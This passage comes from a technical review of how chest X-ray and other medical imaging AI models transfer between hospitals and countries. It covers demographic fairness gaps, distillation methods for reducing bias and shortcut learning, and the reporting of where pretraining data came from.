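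The thresholds transferred even less well than the rankings. Rafferty and Rajan set them on the training hospital's images and used the same ones for the other hospitals. A ResNet-50 trained on ChestX-ray14 had an AUROC of 0.88 in Spain, but its specificity (the proportion of images without a finding that it correctly calls negative) fell from 76% at the training hospital to 18%. In Boston it was 0.1%, so the network called almost every image positive. A new threshold could correct much of the problem in Spain but would help less in Boston, where the AUROC was only 0.66.

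Poor labels may also have lowered the scores. Rafferty and Rajan's label review covered 120 images from each collection. The two radiologists agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels, and with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. For pneumothorax, agreement was between 20% and 40%. At least one radiologist rejected the label on 70 of the CheXpert images, and the original report supported the radiologist in 64 of these. The sample had equal numbers of images for each label, so the overall error rate may differ. But with labels this poor, a cross-hospital test partly measures whether a network reproduces the labelling software's mistakes.

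#### Hospitals outside the public collections

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI Across Multinational Public and Private Datasets*, tested ten published models on seven public collections and on five sets of hospital images from China, Japan and Germany that none of the models had trained on. At the threshold where a model detects 95% of cases, the two best models had a specificity of only 37%, and about four in five of their positive results were false alarms.

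Most models did worse on the unseen hospital images. Specificity was 9 and 13 percentage points lower for the two best models, and 15 points lower for a DenseNet. Prevalence has no direct effect on specificity at a fixed sensitivity, so a difference in prevalence can't fully explain the drop. The public scores may also overstate the performance of models that trained on images from the same collections.

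Radiograph datasets from the same country can differ greatly. In one of the two German datasets, 85% of images are labeled with an enlarged heart and 18% with a fracture. In the other, 32% are labeled with an enlarged heart and 82% with a fracture. The hospitals may have selected different patients or used different criteria for what counts as abnormal. A comparison of performance on German and Chinese radiographs would therefore depend heavily on which German dataset the researchers used.

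### Models tested in Nigeria and Spain

*Analyzing Cross-Population Domain Shift in Chest X-Ray Image Classification* (Musa, Adamu and colleagues, MICCAI 2024) reports a test on 6,345 chest radiographs from a teaching hospital in Kano, Nigeria. Physicians labelled 2,340 as tuberculosis, 1,445 as pneumonia and 2,560 as normal. The researchers started three networks from ImageNet weights, froze the early layers, and trained each on a different foreign dataset.

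They then adapted the networks using 80% of the Nigerian images and tested them on the rest. During adaptation, they trained a second network to classify images as Nigerian or foreign from their features, while the first network learned features that made this impossible. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

| Training images | Tested on the same collection | Tested in Nigeria | Tested in Nigeria after adaptation |
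|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou, China | 79.6 | 62.5 | 81.9 |
| Hanoi, Vietnam | 96.3 | 66.0 | 89.4 |
| Collection from Qatar University | 94.9 | 71.7 | 88.7 |
| Kano, Nigeria | – | – | 90.1 |

The fall was large in every case, but differences between populations may explain little of it. The Guangzhou images come from young children, and neither the Guangzhou nor the Qatar collection has a tuberculosis label, although 37% of the Nigerian images show tuberculosis. A network that never predicts tuberculosis could classify at most 63% of the full Nigerian set correctly. The Guangzhou network came within a percentage point of that limit, but the Qatar network exceeded it, so Musa and colleagues must have matched the labels in some way they don't describe.

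Adapting the networks to local images recovered most of the lost accuracy. But a network trained only on the roughly 5,000 Nigerian images was at least as accurate as the adapted ones, so the foreign images brought no visible benefit. A hospital with 500 images might gain more from foreign data, but the study didn't test this. It also can't show whether the country of a teacher's pretraining images matters, since all the networks were pretrained on the same everyday photographs.

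#### From Britain to Granada

In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten models on images from 25 British hospital centres. On images from Leeds, which had supplied no training images, the models' AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.78, about the same as on the test images from the training hospitals. On images from Granada, Spain, they ranged from 0.59 to 0.71.

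At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the best model detected 65% of cases in Leeds but only 30% in Granada. The threshold failed in the opposite direction in Rafferty and Rajan's tests, so a hospital can't predict whether an imported threshold will produce too many positive results or too few.

Harkness and colleagues acknowledge that the British and Spanish labels differed. In Britain, an image counted as COVID-19 if the patient tested positive between 14 days before and 28 days after the X-ray. In Granada, the test had to fall within 24 hours of the X-ray. The Spanish researchers had also cropped the images, selected them by hand, and used only one view and one type of machine. Of their 426 positive images, 76 showed no visible sign of COVID-19.

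Four of the models were pretrained on CheXpert and five on ImageNet. Between Leeds and Granada, AUROC fell by an average of 0.07 for the CheXpert models and 0.06 for the ImageNet models, so pretraining on American radiographs brought no obvious advantage in Spain. This evidence is weak because the models also differed in design.

### The groups that CheXzero misses

Overall accuracy can hide larger losses in some groups of patients. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examined this for CheXzero, which was trained to match MIMIC-CXR radiographs with their reports, without disease labels. The researchers tested it on about 859,000 images from the three American collections as well as PadChest and VinDr-CXR.

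In MIMIC-CXR, CheXzero misclassified sick patients as healthy most often if they were women, aged 18 to 40, or Black, and the rate was even higher for Black women. These figures cover the whole dataset, presumably including images CheXzero was trained on, but the researchers also found consistent differences in CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and VinDr-CXR.

The researchers also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. The model was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, with AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.94 for three findings. But its proportion of missed cases differed more than the radiologists' did by sex, age and race, and between White men and Black women. The researchers report a similar result for VinDr-CXR, where they could compare only sex and age.

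The published *p* values, one of which is around 10⁻²⁰⁶, overstate the certainty of the comparison with radiologists. About 5% of all CheXpert images are of Black patients, and at that rate the 666 test images would include about 36, with fewer for any given finding. The researchers also averaged the three radiologists' results, which evens out chance errors, while the model had only one set of results. Other radiologists supplied the labels treated as correct, so any error that radiologists tend to share would not count against the human readers.

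In PadChest, the researchers examined 48 findings in 39,053 images that physicians labelled by hand. The proportion of missed cases differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 for 45 findings. Some of the widest gaps were calculated from very few images. For tracheostomy tubes, the age gap was 100 points, but only 163 images showed one, and 9% of PadChest images are of patients aged 18 to 40.

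Which type of training looked fairer also depended on where the test images came from. On images from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston dataset, CheXzero had smaller fairness gaps than a DenseNet trained on disease labels, although the two had almost the same AUROC for "no finding". On the other four collections, the DenseNet generally had the smaller gaps. A hospital that chose between them using the Boston results might pick the less fair model for its own patients.

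### Fairness at one hospital and the next

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, all starting from ImageNet weights, for four tasks: "no finding", effusion, pneumothorax and an enlarged heart. Some networks were trained in the ordinary way, and others with methods meant to make them fairer, such as giving more weight to small groups or removing information about age, sex or race from the features.

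These methods worked in Boston, where several of them nearly closed the gap in missed-disease rates between groups with little loss of AUROC. The researchers then tested the networks on images from five other collections.

A network's AUROC in Boston was a good guide to its AUROC elsewhere, but its fairness in Boston did not reliably predict its fairness elsewhere. For effusion, networks with a small fairness gap between age groups in Boston also had a small one elsewhere (correlation 0.98). For pneumothorax, when patients were grouped by both sex and race, the correlation was −0.50, so the networks that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of task and patient attribute, 5 had a negative correlation and 3 had a weak positive one.

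Yang and colleagues explain the failures by splitting the gap at the new hospital into parts:

new gap = old gap + (change in women's error rate − change in men's error rate)

One network trained at Stanford to recognise "no finding" missed disease about equally often in women and men there, with a difference of 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, its rate of missed disease rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points. Almost all of the new gap came from the move, so equalising error rates at Stanford could not have prevented it.

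The equation shows which group lost more but not why. The cause could be any of the four described above, and it may affect one group more than another. For example, if more women than men at the new hospital are X-rayed at the bedside, a network that performs poorly on bedside images will make errors on women more often. An outdated threshold is unlikely to be the main reason, since Yang and colleagues chose thresholds separately for each dataset.

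#### Choosing a model before the move

A developer usually has to choose a model without seeing the new hospital's images. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing, using only the original hospital's data, across 42 combinations of new dataset, task and attribute. Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the patient's group led, on average, to smaller gaps between patient groups in the new data than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Among the training methods, one that removes group information from the features did best.

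Yang and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Gupta and colleagues' finding that attribute encoding doesn't predict fairness. But Gupta and colleagues compared adapters on one frozen encoder and measured AUROC, while Yang and colleagues compared fully trained networks and measured errors at a threshold. Removing an attribute during training may also remove other hospital-specific clues correlated with it. It is reasonable to use Yang and colleagues' result to choose between models that perform about equally well, but it is an average over many settings, so it can't guarantee a fair model at any particular hospital.

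Two measures of fairness also conflicted. For "no finding", networks with more equal error rates across groups had larger calibration differences between those groups.

The study shows how fairness across sex and age groups changes when models move between countries, but its evidence on race comes only from moving models between Boston and Stanford.

### American race categories in other countries

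*Lost in Translation*, an abstract by Bachina, Garin and colleagues for the 2026 meeting of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, tests whether networks trained on American radiographs can recognise patient groups in other countries. The team trained separate networks to predict sex, age and race, then applied them to seven datasets from Brazil, India, Japan, Spain, China and Vietnam.

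The networks that predict sex and age transferred well. The AUROC for sex was above 0.98 on American images and above 0.90 on most of the foreign datasets. For age, it was above 0.80 in both cases. The network that predicts race also reached at least 0.82 on images from other American hospitals, but abroad its predictions differed substantially from the racial makeup of each country's population.

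The foreign datasets don't record patients' race, so Bachina and colleagues could compare the predictions only with national census figures. This is a weak test in Brazil and Spain, because a hospital's patients may differ from the national population. It is stronger in the Asian countries, where more than 99% of people would count as "Asian" in the American census. A network that classifies many patients there as White or Black is clearly wrong by the American definition.

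Even so, the image features could still carry the signal. Suppose 3% of a network's training images show Asian patients, as in MIMIC-CXR, and a new image has features that are ten times as common in Asian patients as in others. The network should estimate the probability that the patient is Asian as

(0.03 × 10) / (0.03 × 10 + 0.97) = 24%

and it would choose another group. At a Vietnamese hospital, the same features would be near-certain evidence. The predictions may therefore fail partly because the network expects an American mix of patients. Testing this would require datasets from outside the United States with several groups and recorded race.

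Racial categories also differ between countries. The American category "Asian" covers people from India, Japan and Vietnam, whose hospitals and environments have little in common. In Britain, "Asian" usually refers to people of South Asian origin. Brazil's census has a large category for people of mixed ancestry, *parda*, which has no direct American equivalent.

The direction of a gap between groups can also change. In Leeds, Harkness and colleagues' models missed fewer COVID-19 cases in Black and Asian patients than in White patients, the reverse of the pattern in many American studies. This doesn't mean the models were biased against White patients, because the groups probably came to hospital for different reasons. 52% of the Leeds images of Black patients were positive for COVID-19, compared with 17% of those of White patients. The Black group also had only 242 images.

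A hospital outside the United States should be cautious about using an American network to fill in missing race labels. Removing American race information from an encoder may not make it fairer there either. Lotter's work suggests that part of this information reflects how American hospitals take X-rays, and removing it may not help the groups that receive worse care in Brazil or India. A local audit would do better to start with sex, age and the factors that affect access to care in that country, such as income, language or distance from a city.

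### Contrary evidence from African brain scans

*Do Medical Foundation Models Generalize on the African Brain?* (Mouheb, Mosquera Rojas and colleagues, 2026) tested four foundation models on MRI scans and found no consistent disadvantage for African patients. The two tasks were recognising dementia and outlining brain tumours. None of the models is known to have been pretrained on the test datasets.

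The dementia comparison used 50 people from Nigeria, 23 of them with dementia, and 97 from the United States. The tumour comparison used 146 scans from sub-Saharan Africa and 150 from the Netherlands. For dementia, the table gives the AUROC of linear classifiers on frozen features. For tumours, it gives the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the correct one and is 1 for a perfect match.

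| Model | Dementia, Nigeria | Dementia, United States | Tumours, Africa | Tumours, Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainIAC | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 3DINO | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| MedSAM2 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Medical-SAM2 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

BrainIAC did slightly better on the African scans in both tasks, and Medical-SAM2 did worse on them in both. The number of training scans had a larger effect. With training sets of the same size, BrainIAC's Dice scores on African and Dutch tumours differed by 0.01. When the researchers added 625 Dutch scans to the 75 used for training, its score on Dutch tumours rose from 0.62 to 0.80.

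The data are too limited to support Mouheb and colleagues' firm conclusion that the models have no inherent bias against African patients. Each dementia test used about 25 Nigerian patients, so an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.08. The Nigerian patients with dementia also differed greatly in age from the healthy ones, so the models may have recognised age instead of disease. The researchers varied the number of training scans only for Dutch tumours, and they ran no formal significance tests.

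The study also differs from Musa and colleagues' in its use of local training. For dementia, and for tumours with BrainIAC and 3DINO, it trained a new classifier or decoder on local scans in each place. Musa and colleagues first moved finished networks without any local training, and most of the loss disappeared once they trained on Nigerian images. The two studies are compatible if an encoder's features transfer better than the classifier on top of them. That would help hospitals with enough labelled images to train their own classifier.

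### Missing comparisons of pretraining countries

Chest radiographs from Africa, South Asia and Latin America are still scarce in this research. Xu and colleagues' benchmark includes none, and Bachina and colleagues used their Brazilian and Indian images only to predict patient attributes. *PaliGemma-CXR* (2025) describes the lack of open African datasets as an obstacle to models suited to local patients. Its developers collected radiographs of people with suspected tuberculosis from urban and rural sites in Uganda. The paper reports 1,835 images in total, but its site counts add up to 2,028, so anyone reusing the data would need to check which images it contains.

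Comparisons of existing encoders can't isolate the effect of where the pretraining images came from. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight encoders with their features frozen. In detecting an enlarged heart, the six medical encoders had AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.95, while the two general ones had 0.84 and 0.87. Medical pretraining helped, but Li and colleagues note that the encoders also differed in data, training method and design, which makes direct comparison difficult. The same difficulty applies to Google's encoder, whose pretraining images came mostly from India.

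None of these studies pretrained the same network on radiographs from two countries and tested both versions in both places. Testing in only one country would not distinguish a home advantage from pretraining images that are better everywhere. For example, an encoder pretrained in India might have an AUROC of 0.86 in Indian hospitals and 0.84 in American ones, while an otherwise identical encoder pretrained in the United States had 0.82 and 0.86. Each encoder would do better than the other in its own country, by 0.04 in India and 0.02 in the United States, for a combined home advantage of 0.06.

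Such an experiment would need several hospitals in each country, so that one hospital's quirks aren't mistaken for a national difference. It would also need the same labelling rules at every hospital and enough patients to calculate sensitivity and false positive rates for each group. Testing both frozen encoders and full fine-tuning could also show how much local training reduces a model's advantage on data from the place where it was pretrained.

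## Training methods that use teachers to reduce bias

Developers can also use a teacher to make a student less biased, because a student that matches its teacher acquires the teacher's strengths as well as its errors. The 2026 study *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* compares students of four teachers that relied to different degrees on a misleading attribute of everyday photographs. The less a teacher relied on the attribute, the more equal its student's error rates were.

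In medical imaging, developers have tried training a separate teacher for each patient group, training a teacher on a small set of carefully chosen images, and training the student not to learn what a model that recognises which hospital an image came from has learned. Developers can instead change the fine-tuning images, set separate thresholds for patient groups, or estimate the student's errors as Yamamoto and Wainwright propose.

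### One teacher per patient group

A network trained on everyone may have to compromise between groups, while a network trained for one group does not. Masroor, Hassan and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Distillation*, use this idea in three steps:

1. Train a network on all patients, giving more weight to difficult images and to groups whose losses differ most from the overall pattern.
2. Freeze the encoder and train a new last layer for each group, using only that group's images. These are the teachers.
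3. Train one more last layer, the student, on all patients. For each image, the student learns to match the teacher for that patient's group.

The student's loss for an image from group *a* is

*L* = *λT*² KL(**s** ‖ **t**ₐ) + (1 − *λ*) *w* *H*(**y**, **s**)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the student's probabilities **s** equal the teacher's probabilities **t**ₐ and grows as they differ more. The weight *w* comes from the first step. Masroor and colleagues set the temperature *T* to 1.5. They set *λ* to 0.95, so the student learns mostly from the teachers.

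Only training requires each patient's group label, so a hospital would not have to enter a patient's race to get a prediction from the student. The teachers and the student are all linear classifiers on the same features, so the student can apply different rules to different groups only if those features reveal the group. The method may therefore depend on the group information that other methods try to remove from the features.

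The table compares this method with ordinary training for recognising radiographs with no finding. "Lowest" is the AUROC of the worse-off group.

| Data and grouping | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, distilled | Lowest, ordinary | Lowest, distilled | Gap, ordinary | Gap, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, age | 0.881 | 0.874 | 0.784 | 0.850 | 0.103 | 0.028 |
| CheXpert, sex | 0.881 | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.877 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
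| CheXpert, race | 0.879 | 0.879 | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| MIMIC-CXR, age | 0.864 | 0.879 | 0.811 | 0.856 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| MIMIC-CXR, sex | 0.865 | 0.878 | 0.856 | 0.869 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| MIMIC-CXR, race | 0.863 | 0.881 | 0.855 | 0.871 | 0.009 | 0.016 |

Fair Distillation clearly narrowed only the age gaps. In MIMIC-CXR, the race gap nearly doubled, but the worse-off group still gained 0.016, so the wider gap is no reason to prefer ordinary training. *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (2025), which trains a separate classifier for each group, sets the standard that a method must beat ordinary training in every group. Fair Distillation doesn't meet that standard in CheXpert, where the better-off age group lost about 0.009.

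The teachers also contributed less than the table suggests. The network from the first step had reduced the CheXpert age gap to 0.026 before any distillation. Distillation raised that network's overall AUROC by an average of 0.006 across the six comparisons. SWAD, a method that averages a network's weights over the course of training and ignores patient groups, had a higher overall AUROC than Fair Distillation in all three CheXpert comparisons.

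Masroor and colleagues' main result is that average AUROC over five medical datasets rose from 0.849 to 0.914. About 70% of that gain comes from an eye dataset with 420 images. The baseline is also uncertain. For skin cancer with patients grouped by sex, they report an AUROC for ordinary training of 0.852 in the main results and 0.889 in a test of the method's components. That difference is larger than any gain in overall AUROC on chest radiographs.

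The race results are hard to interpret because the study compares White patients with everyone else. It describes the second group as Black or Asian, but that group contains 97,160 of the 222,793 CheXpert images (44%), while Black and Asian patients make up only about 16% of the people in CheXpert. Many of these images probably come from patients of unknown race, so the gap of 0.001 between the two groups is weak evidence about Black patients.

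#### Thresholds and missing group labels

Masroor and colleagues measured only AUROC for classification, so their results don't show whether error rates at a shared threshold became more equal. Those rates might even become less equal. In CheXpert, 15% of images from patients aged 60 or under have no finding, compared with 6% of images from older patients. A teacher trained only on the younger group will learn its higher rate of images with no finding, and a student that copies the teacher could miss more disease in younger patients at a shared threshold. Bernhardt and colleagues warned of the same problem in ordinary networks.

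The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the method's effect at an unseen hospital is unknown. To use the method, a hospital would need group labels for its training patients and enough patients in each group to train a teacher. Only the first step changes the encoder's weights, so a hospital that receives frozen features from a vendor could still carry out the other two steps, although Masroor and colleagues did not test this.

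Some newer methods try to work without the usual group labels. In *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) search for hidden groups of patients whose images look similar. *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation* (2025) combines several teachers and gives more weight to those that push the student in a different direction from a deliberately biased model.

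### A specialist teacher trained on clean images

A specialist teacher needs no group labels, but it does need a small set of images without the misleading clue. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, tested this on pneumothorax, using 2,914 CheXpert images for training. They planted one of three clues in the student's images: faint noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a random place. The training procedure has four steps:

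1. Set aside 20% of the images (about 580), with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients and no planted clue. Train the teacher on them and freeze it.
2. Attach a small linear classifier, or probe, to each of the teacher's intermediate layers and train it to detect the disease.
3. Train the student on the remaining images, which contain the clue. Attach probes to its intermediate layers as well, and retrain them after each pass through the data.
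4. During the student's training, penalise differences between its predictions and the teacher's, both at the final output and at the probes.

The loss is

*L* = *H*(**y**, **s**) + Σᵢ KL(**s**ᵢ ‖ **t**ᵢ)

where the sum covers the final output and the selected intermediate layers. Every term has the same weight.

#### Why the middle layers matter

If the clue always accompanies the disease, a student that detects the clue can give the same answer on every training image as a teacher that detects the disease. Training the student to match the teacher's final outputs then does little to discourage the shortcut. But a simple clue often lets the student reach its answer in an earlier layer.

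Boland and colleagues measured confidence by how far the probes' predictions were from 0.5. Networks trained with the noise became overconfident in the earliest layers, while those trained with a square became overconfident mainly in later layers. Early layers can detect noise because it is a simple texture, but recognising a square takes more processing.

Suppose that for a patient with pneumothorax, the teacher's early probe gives a probability of 0.55 and the student's gives 0.99 because of the noise. The KL penalty is 0.54. If their final outputs are 0.90 and 0.99, the penalty on those outputs is only 0.07. Matching the early layer therefore penalizes the student much more for using the noise.

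The table shows results on CheXpert images in which the clue was equally common in sick and healthy patients, although it had always accompanied the disease during training. The sensitivity gap is the difference in sensitivity between images where the clue matches the correct diagnosis and images where it doesn't.

| Training | AUROC: noise | AUROC: fixed square | AUROC: random square | Gap: noise | Gap: fixed square | Gap: random square |
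|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Teacher, final output only | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Teacher, five more layers | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary, no clue in training | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Matching intermediate layers made a large difference, but part of that difference may come from giving the teacher more weight. Adding five layers raises the number of teacher terms in the loss from one to six, while the label still has one. A fairer comparison would match only the final output but give it six times the weight. Boland and colleagues picked the layers at random throughout the network, so the experiment doesn't show that the middle ones work better than the early or late ones. Matching all 17 intermediate layers worked about as well as matching five.

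The study separates ranking from threshold effects better than Fair Distillation does, because it reports both AUROC and sensitivity at a fixed threshold of 0.5, and includes clean test images, which contain no clue. The ordinary network trained with the random square had an AUROC of 0.70 on clean images, compared with 0.55 when some images contained the square. It could still recognise much of the disease, but the square distorted its scores. The ordinary network trained with noise had an AUROC of 0.49 even on clean images, so it had barely learned to recognise pneumothorax. The specialist's students had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.76 on clean images for all three clues.

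#### Teacher images from another hospital

Boland and colleagues also tested the CheXpert students on 1,000 images from MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from a hospital that neither the student nor the teacher had seen. The AUROC was 0.73 for noise and 0.76 for both squares. Ordinary training gave 0.46 for noise and 0.55 and 0.69 for the squares, and a network trained on clean CheXpert images reached 0.74. This is good evidence that the students learned signs of disease that carry over to another hospital, though the comparison covers only AUROC.

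A hospital with no clean images of its own might use images from another source. To test this, the researchers trained the teacher on MIMIC-CXR and the student on CheXpert, where the clue now accompanied the disease label 95% of the time. A teacher trained on about 400 MIMIC-CXR images reduced the student's reliance on the clue, but less than one trained on about 140 CheXpert images. Using more MIMIC-CXR images improved the results. With a small training set, the larger of two teacher designs performed better when tested on images from a different source.

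These numbers may understate how many images a hospital needs. The researchers describe the 140 images as 10% of the CheXpert training set, but 10% of 2,914 is about 290. They may have counted only one of the two classes, in which case the true total for the 400 images would also be double, about 800. The experiment involved only two hospitals, so it doesn't show how such a student would perform at a third.

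The teacher's images also have to be very clean. The student's results were noticeably worse when the noise or fixed square appeared in just 5% of the teacher's pneumothorax images. The random square did little harm even at 15%. Boland and colleagues therefore advise removing the most easily recognised clues first, such as treatment devices and hospital logos.

All the clues on radiographs were artificial. A real clue such as a chest drain is harder to remove than an artificial square, because patients with a drain may differ from other patients in how ill they are and how staff took the image. The curated set can also introduce a new bias if it contains too few patients from some groups. For example, a random set of 580 CheXpert images would include only about 29 of Black patients. Boland and colleagues did not measure differences between patient groups.

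The student has to learn new weights in its intermediate layers, so a hospital can't use the method on a vendor's frozen encoder. The method also needs a way to decide when to stop training. In the radiograph experiments, the researchers used validation images in which the clue was equally common in both classes, but a hospital may not have such images. Without them, the method still reduced bias on artificial brain scans, but a significant gap remained.

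### Penalising features that reveal the hospital

Pathology encoders, which turn microscope images of tissue into features, can also learn which hospital an image came from, because laboratories stain and scan tissue differently. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distillation to Customise Debiased, Disease-Specific Pathology Foundation Models*, tried to keep this information out of a smaller encoder for breast cancer. They used 1,133 tissue slides from 40 sites, with each slide divided into small tiles.

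They first trained a "noise model" to predict each tile's site of origin, then froze it. The student learned to match the features of one or three large pathology encoders while avoiding those of the noise model. The loss is

*L* = ‖**t** − **h**‖² + 0.0001 × [1 − cos(**a**, **g**)]

averaged over the tiles. Here **t** is the combined features of the large encoders, and **h** is the student's attempt to reproduce them. In the second part, the adversarial term, **a** is the noise model's features and **g** is an attempt to reconstruct them from the student's features. The cosine is 1 if **a** and **g** point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

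Ordinary training would reduce this loss by making **g** more like **a**, which would teach the student to recognise hospitals. A gradient reversal layer prevents this by reversing the sign of the gradient before it reaches the student, so the student's weights change to make **g** less like **a**.

The position of that layer matters. In the usual design, the small network that produces **g** keeps learning to identify the hospital, while the student learns features that make this harder. In the published formula, the reversal comes after the small network, so both networks receive the reversed correction. Training could then make **g** point exactly opposite to **a**, which would require the student to keep the information about the hospital. The released code may arrange this differently.

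#### Gains over plain distillation

The table shows average results for eight student networks taught by three large encoders. Plain distillation uses only the first part of the loss. Balanced accuracy is the percentage of correct answers in each class, averaged over the classes.

| Test data | Balanced accuracy, plain | Balanced accuracy, adversarial | AUROC, plain | AUROC, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
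| Yale HER2 (192 slides) | 85.1 | 87.1 | 0.926 | 0.930 |
| SLN-Breast (130 slides) | 90.1 | 91.3 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| BRACS (547 slides, seven classes) | 42.2 | 44.7 | 0.828 | 0.833 |

Balanced accuracy rose in 23 of the 24 combinations of student and test data and stayed the same in the other. The average gain was small, at 1.9 percentage points, and AUROC rose by only 0.005. For the two-class tasks, much of the gain in balanced accuracy may therefore come from scores that fit the cut-off better, with little change in how the model ranks cases.

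The test sets are also small. SLN-Breast has about 26 test slides, so misclassifying one more slide lowers ordinary accuracy by about four percentage points. Each result is an average of five runs, but the researchers don't report how much the runs varied. Ruling out chance is especially important here because the adversarial term can add at most 0.0002 to the loss.

Another version of the method also trained the student to give similar predictions for different crops of a tile, including tiles with artificial colour casts, blur and noise. This often improved the results further, though some of the smallest students did worse. The results from this version can't isolate the effect of hiding the hospital.

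Chen, Hu and colleagues also did not check whether a new probe predicted the hospital less accurately from the student's features. Better accuracy alone doesn't show that the student lost information about the hospital, since an extra term can improve training in other ways. They did not compare patient groups either.

Distillation used none of the three test collections, but a new classifier was trained on 80% of the slides in two of them and 84% in the third. The evaluation therefore tests whether the student's features are useful at a new site with local training data, not whether a finished model works there without such data.

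Distillation requires the large encoders' features but not their weights, and it needs no disease labels. It also requires images from several hospitals and a record of which hospital each image came from, so a hospital with only its own images could not train the noise model.

Applying the method to chest radiographs could remove useful information along with the bias. Normal images are more common in MIMIC-CXR than in CheXpert, so signs of disease help to distinguish the two collections. Penalising the student for recognising the hospital could therefore make it worse at detecting disease. Training the noise model on images from each hospital with the same mix of diseases would reduce this risk.

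## Reporting where pretraining data came from

Researchers may test an encoder on public radiographs that were also used to pretrain it, and outsiders can find this out only if they know what it was trained on. Lotfinia and colleagues checked their 125,992 chest radiograph test images against Microsoft's published list of the image files used to pretrain RAD-DINO, and found 114,625 of them (91%) on it. They matched the images by file name, or by patient, study and view for CheXpert.

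| Collection | Test images | On RAD-DINO's list |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 44,636 | 40,828 |
| CheXpert | 29,318 | 29,318 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 25,596 | 25,596 |
| PadChest | 22,045 | 18,883 |
| Two Vietnamese collections | 4,397 | 0 |

RAD-DINO learned from these images without labels, but its features may still suit these images better than those from a new hospital. The problem may be worse for another encoder in the study, a DenseNet-121 from the TorchXRayVision library, because it learned from the disease labels of the same four collections. Lotfinia and colleagues do not report how many images overlap for that encoder.

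They repeated the analysis without the two encoders, which left 91 models. Within hospitals, the false positive rate still differed significantly between race groups in 89 of these models, and AUROC did in none, so the overlap doesn't explain their main result. The overlap matters more when researchers rank encoders, because an encoder pretrained on the test images has an advantage. Microsoft pretrained RAD-DINO on all but 668 of CheXpert's 224,316 images, so testing it on CheXpert can't measure how it performs at a hospital absent from its pretraining data.

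### An encoder with only a summary

For its own encoder, Google gives a short description of the data. Version 2 learned from MIMIC-CXR and two private collections.

| Source | Images | Patients | Images per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 243,324 | 60,523 | 4.0 |
| Academic medical centre in Illinois | 165,182 | 12,988 | 12.7 |
| Five hospitals in India | 485,082 | 348,335 | 1.4 |

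These sources add up to 893,588 images, but the total in the same document is 821,544. *Health AI Developer Foundations* (2024), a Google paper on this family of encoders, mentions more than a million radiographs from five hospitals in India and four in the United States. The numbers may belong to different versions or stages of training, but an outsider can't tell which.

The confusion leaves it unclear how much of the encoder's data is Indian. The auditors at Imperial College London reported more than 700,000 Indian images for the earlier version, at least 85% of its 821,544 images. In the table, 54% of the images and 83% of the patients are from India.

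The last column suggests a possible shortcut. Patients with nearly 13 radiographs each were probably in hospital for a long time, while those with one or two may have come for a check-up. If the American images show sicker patients, the encoder could have learned to use an image's source as a clue to disease. Google's description doesn't include the share of abnormal images from each source, which would help to settle this.

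The overlap between training and test images is also uncertain. Lotfinia and colleagues' study contains 243,345 frontal MIMIC-CXR images, 21 more than Google reports for version 2, so version 2 was probably trained on nearly all of them. Without a list of its training images, a researcher who wants to test it on MIMIC-CXR can't tell which images to exclude.

Outsiders can't fill such gaps, although the Radiological Society of North America has published a structured description of the audited version, *Chest Radiography Foundation Model (as studied for bias)*, with entries for the model's use, inputs and limitations.

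### What a record should contain

A useful record covers every stage of training, from the first everyday photographs to the last fine-tuning, with the same entries for each stage.

| Entry | What the developer should state |
|---|---|
| Sites and countries | Number of images and patients from each site |
| Dates | First and last examination at each site |
| Patient attributes | Number of patients in each group, who assigned the categories, and how many values are missing |
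| Equipment and views | Manufacturers, type of detector, share of bedside images, and any processing before training |
| Labels | Whether software or radiologists produced them, and how uncertain cases were handled |
| Exclusions | Which images the developer removed, how many, and why |
| Overlap | A list of image files, or the public collections and splits used |
| Version | An identifier for the exact weights and for the model they started from |

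Missing values can make a dataset's demographic percentages much less certain. In CheXpert, 4.8% of patients are labeled Black and 28.2% have no known race, so the true share of Black patients could be anywhere from 4.8% to 33%. Among patients whose race is known, it is 6.7%. If a developer publishes only one of these percentages, readers can't tell how uncertain it is.

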